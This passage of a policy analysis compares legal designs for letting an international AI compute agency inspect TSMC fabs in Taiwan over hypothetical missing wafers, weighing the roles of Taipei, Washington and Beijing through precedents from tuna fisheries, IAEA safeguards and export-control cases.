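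Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the team. Taipei could reject PRC nationals, but Beijing could reject everyone else if it had made the request, so the two would need to agree on a list of inspectors beforehand. The draft also lets officials from a party search people and vehicles leaving the site while a team waits for access. Read literally, this would allow Chinese officials to stop lorries outside a fab in Tainan. Taipei would have to get that clause changed before joining.

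Washington and Beijing would both receive whatever the agency learned. If Taipei refused access, the council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. Taipei would have the same say as an ordinary party, including the right to raise disputes. When another party raises a concern, the draft gives the accused government five days to clarify it. That might be enough time to explain an accounting error.

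### A separate instrument of commitment

Taiwan could instead accept the rules in a separate document, as it did for Pacific tuna fishing, and an annex to the main agreement would set out Taiwan's rights. Taipei would admit the inspectors, and the annex could provide for arbitration if it refused.

The tuna commission also had a rule on whose inspectors could board Taiwanese boats. Its boarding procedures applied in full between a party and Taiwan only after that party had notified the commission. WCPFC lists notices from New Zealand, the Cook Islands, the United States, Japan, France, Australia and Canada, but none from the PRC. According to a cable published by Scoop, a Taiwanese diplomat complained to American officials in 2006 that the boarding language singled Taiwan out. FiskerForum's *Taiwanese fishing vessels accept NZ's high seas boarding and inspection* reports that Taiwan's Fisheries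 Agency nevertheless later called such inspections an obligation and normal practice. The notification rule lasted from December 2006 until February 2026, when the measure containing it became historical, according to WCPFC.

Under a similar rule, the agency could send to Tainan only nationals of governments that had filed a notice. Japan and the Netherlands could file one fairly easily. Beijing probably would not, because a notice about inspections between itself and Taiwan would imply that they were two separate participants. Beijing would then be excluding its own nationals, so Taipei would not have to. The parallel with boardings at sea is imperfect, because national authorities carry those out, whereas the agency's inspectors would be international staff.

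The main agreement would determine who saw the data unless the annex set limits. The annex could also let Taipei take part in decisions, as the Pacific convention does. Beijing could keep the annex out of the agreement during negotiations, and could block individual inspections if the draft's consensus rule remained.

### A three-way agreement with Washington and the agency

Under the design that Scher and colleagues suggest, Taipei, Washington and the agency would sign an inspection agreement modelled on the nuclear one. The existing nuclear rules already provide most of a procedure for the missing wafers:

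1. Before any problem arose, the agency would propose inspectors to Taipei by name, nationality and grade. Taipei could object to any of them, then or later, but the agency's head could refer repeated refusals to its board.
2. An ordinary visit would require a week's notice. To investigate an incident, the agency would have to give no more than 24 hours.
3. Taiwanese officials could accompany the inspectors as long as they did not delay them. The inspectors could examine the plant, audit its records, take measurements and question staff.
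4. If TSMC and the agency disagreed about the count, the agency's figure would stand until they settled the matter.
5. Taipei would receive the results and could send the board its own report.

Most of these rules come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), which the trilateral nuclear agreement largely incorporates. The rule about disputed counts is in the agreement itself, published by the IAEA, and covers plutonium and similar material. For chips, it would prevent a dispute over the count from delaying the search. Suppose TSMC said it had scrapped all 3,000 wafers, but inspectors found evidence for only 2,000. The agency would record the other 1,000 wafers, or 48,000 chips, as missing and keep looking.

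Taipei could use its objections to keep PRC nationals out. Washington would receive the inventory, as it does under the nuclear agreement, and the main compute agreement would determine what Beijing saw. Taipei would have a say in any change to its own agreement and could take disputes to arbitration, but it would have no vote on the general rules.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

The nuclear agreement's legal method suits chips quite well. The agreement covers plutonium that Taiwan produces in a listed reactor, so a chip agreement modeled on it could cover the missing wafers even though Taiwan made them itself.

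The analogy is weaker for chips because Taiwan is now the supplier. Taiwan could give up plutonium without closing its power stations, but AI chips are one of TSMC's main products. If Taipei refused to admit the inspectors, Washington could hold back parts for TSMC's machines, but doing so would also delay chips for American companies.

Most of the chips' users are also abroad, so a copy of the nuclear agreement would require much more of the United States than the original does. Under the nuclear agreement, Washington accepts inspection of the material on its own inventory and promises not to use it for military purposes. For chips, the American inventory could become the larger one, because so many go to American data centres. Washington would have to admit the agency to those data centres, and it would almost certainly refuse to rule out military use.

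The fallback to American inspectors would also be less convincing. It made sense when the United States wanted to stop Taiwan from building a nuclear bomb, but the United States might benefit if some AI chips went uncounted. Beijing would have good reason to doubt American officials who reported finding the missing wafers in a scrap bin. A better fallback would use inspectors from several other countries, chosen in advance.

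Disputes over chips would also need faster answers. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, but AI chips usually work for only a few. A year of arbitration could use up much of that time while somebody trained a prohibited model, so the agency's decisions would have to take effect during the arbitration, as the nuclear agreement allows.

Beijing's veto is the greatest difference from the nuclear case. Under the MIRI draft, Beijing could intervene at several points:

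- Before any wafers went missing, Beijing could veto the three-way agreement or the agency's inspection rules.
- When the agency asked to search the fab, Beijing could withhold its consent or demand that the team include PRC nationals.
- After the search, it could argue that tracking at the fab had failed, and veto the agency's decision to let production resume.

A veto on reopening would be the most dangerous for Taiwan, because Beijing could keep a fab closed over about a day's output. Delegating the council's powers to the agency would not help, because each member would keep its veto over delegated decisions under the draft.

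The drafters could instead have the council approve the three-way agreement once. After that, the agency's head could order any inspection the agreement allowed, and a discrepancy could halt only the affected production line, for a fixed number of days. A longer halt would require the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Beijing would object that Washington could protect TSMC by refusing consent, though Beijing could protect Chinese fabs the same way. Beijing might accept the arrangement if it received the wafer totals at the same time as Washington.

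Signing would also be harder than in 1971, when an ROC representative could sign in his government's name alongside an American official. Today AIT and TECRO would probably sign with the agency, and Beijing would have to tolerate a new agreement, whereas the 1971 one predates its IAEA membership.

### A declaration backed by an AIT–TECRO agreement

Taipei could declare that it will follow the compute agreement's rules, and take on detailed duties in an agreement between AIT and TECRO. Declarations can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements obliged it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It is uncertain whether a declaration would bind Taiwan in the same way, so its duties would rest mainly on the AIT–TECRO agreement.

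The agency would have no independent right to enter the Tainan fab. It would report the discrepancy to Washington, which would ask Taipei to admit American officials. Taipei could also invite inspectors from the agency or other countries. Washington would normally see the results first and decide what to share. If Taipei refused access, Washington could restrict trade.

Taipei would have a strong say in the bilateral terms but none in the compute agreement. Beijing could not block the arrangement, but it would have little reason to trust an American report that all 3,000 wafers were accounted for. The design would be more useful as preparation for an international inspection system, because Washington and Taipei could start without waiting for other governments.

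### Acceptance by Beijing on Taiwan's behalf

If Beijing accepted the agreement on Taiwan's behalf, it would have 24 hours to open the Tainan fab to inspectors, even though it does not control the fab. As the inspected party, Beijing could approve or reject inspectors and would receive the results. Taipei would have no say and would probably turn the inspectors away.

In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a similar presumption could apply to AI. The presumption would be misleading here, because Taipei would have reason to refuse even if every wafer were in the scrap store. The PRC would formally be in breach, but the pressure might fall on Taiwan.

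### TSMC's contracts and American technology rules

TSMC's customers and suppliers could also require audits of its fabs in their contracts, and American export rules already apply to those fabs. TSMC would admit the auditors, the contracts could specify their nationality, and the results would go to TSMC's business partners and the US Commerce Department. Taipei would have no formal say, though it could refuse the auditors visas. Beijing could pressure the companies but could not veto the audits.

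Some checks would not require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials or accredited auditors inspect chips by live video. They would check serial numbers, and a switched-on chip could confirm its identity cryptographically. This would not find the missing wafers, because unfinished dies cannot confirm their identity. Fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings, which nuclear inspectors use, would help more if TSMC had already installed them around its wafer stores.

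A wafer count could have balanced perfectly in the Sophgo case, because the problem was who received the chips. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to China, only after the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor in 2024, according to Claims Journal (2025). TSMC had reportedly made nearly three million chips like the one inside the Huawei processor, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. That is about twenty times as many as the missing wafers would yield. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in Huawei's next processor as well. Inspectors would therefore have to check who the customers are as well as how many wafers are made.

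Fines also come late. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that it was unclear how or when the investigation would end. In another case, the American toolmaker Applied Materials paid more than $252 million for unlawful shipments to China's SMIC, according to *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (Fenwick, 2026). That was the legal maximum, about twice the value of the shipments.

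If TSMC charged $16,000 a wafer, the upper figure Tom's Hardware uses, the missing wafers would be worth $48 million. A fine of twice that value would be $96 million, far less than the $4.5 billion the finished chips might fetch. Losing access to American tools would be a heavier penalty.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who admits inspectors | Which nationals may enter | Who sees the data | After a refusal | Taipei's voice | Can Beijing block it? |
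|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in a new category | Taipei | Those whom Taipei and the requesting party approve | The agency, Washington and Beijing | Council penalties, possibly protective actions | An ordinary party's | Yes, at entry and before each search |
| Separate instrument | Taipei | Nationals of governments that have filed a notice | The agency, and others as the text provides | Arbitration or trade limits | A share in decisions if the annex grants it | Yes, in negotiations, and before a search if the veto remains |
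| Three-way agreement | Taipei | Agency staff whom Taipei has accepted | The agency and Washington, with Beijing's share set by the main text | Action by the agency's board, then fallback inspectors | Over its own agreement | Yes under the MIRI draft, or only at the start if the drafters change the veto |
| Declaration with an AIT–TECRO agreement | Taipei | Americans and others whom Taipei invites | Washington, which decides what to share | American trade measures | Over the bilateral terms | No |
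| PRC acceptance for Taiwan | Beijing on paper, but only Taipei could do so | Those whom Beijing and the requesting party approve | The agency, Washington and Beijing, if anyone gets in | A dispute over responsibility | None | Yes |
| Contracts and American rules | TSMC | Auditors named in contracts and American officials | TSMC, its partners and the US Commerce Department | Fines or loss of supplies | None, apart from control of visas | No |

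### Combinations for different political conditions

If Washington and Beijing both wanted an agreement and Beijing would tolerate Taiwan as something less than a state, the best option would be to combine a separate instrument with a three-way inspection agreement. The instrument could secure Taiwan's trade and give it a say, while the three-way agreement would cover access to the fabs. Notices like those used in the Pacific could settle which countries' nationals may enter them.

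Beijing might want a compute agreement but reject any annex on Taiwan. The three-way agreement could then stand alone if Beijing did not object to the agency signing it. Other governments would have to decide for themselves whether the agency's findings justified normal trade with Taiwan, and Taipei would have no vote on the rules.

Full membership would be realistic mainly if relations between Beijing and Taipei improved greatly. The drafters would then need to give Taiwan a permanent seat so that it did not lose it after the next election. Beijing's acceptance on Taiwan's behalf would provide reliable access only if Beijing governed the island.

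Without Beijing, the United States could combine an AIT–TECRO agreement with its own technology rules, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could make parallel agreements with Taipei. The allies could begin with shared wafer records and cameras and add searches later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that even the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Beijing would probably distrust the early figures, but if it joined, it could ask an international agency to check the records.

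Conditions in December 2026 are closest to this allied case. Even on military AI, where Trump and Xi have reached an understanding, neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Washington and Taipei could still rehearse the search for the missing wafers and agree on how TSMC records scrap, which Taiwanese agency would take the inspectors' call and how quickly it could get them into the fab.
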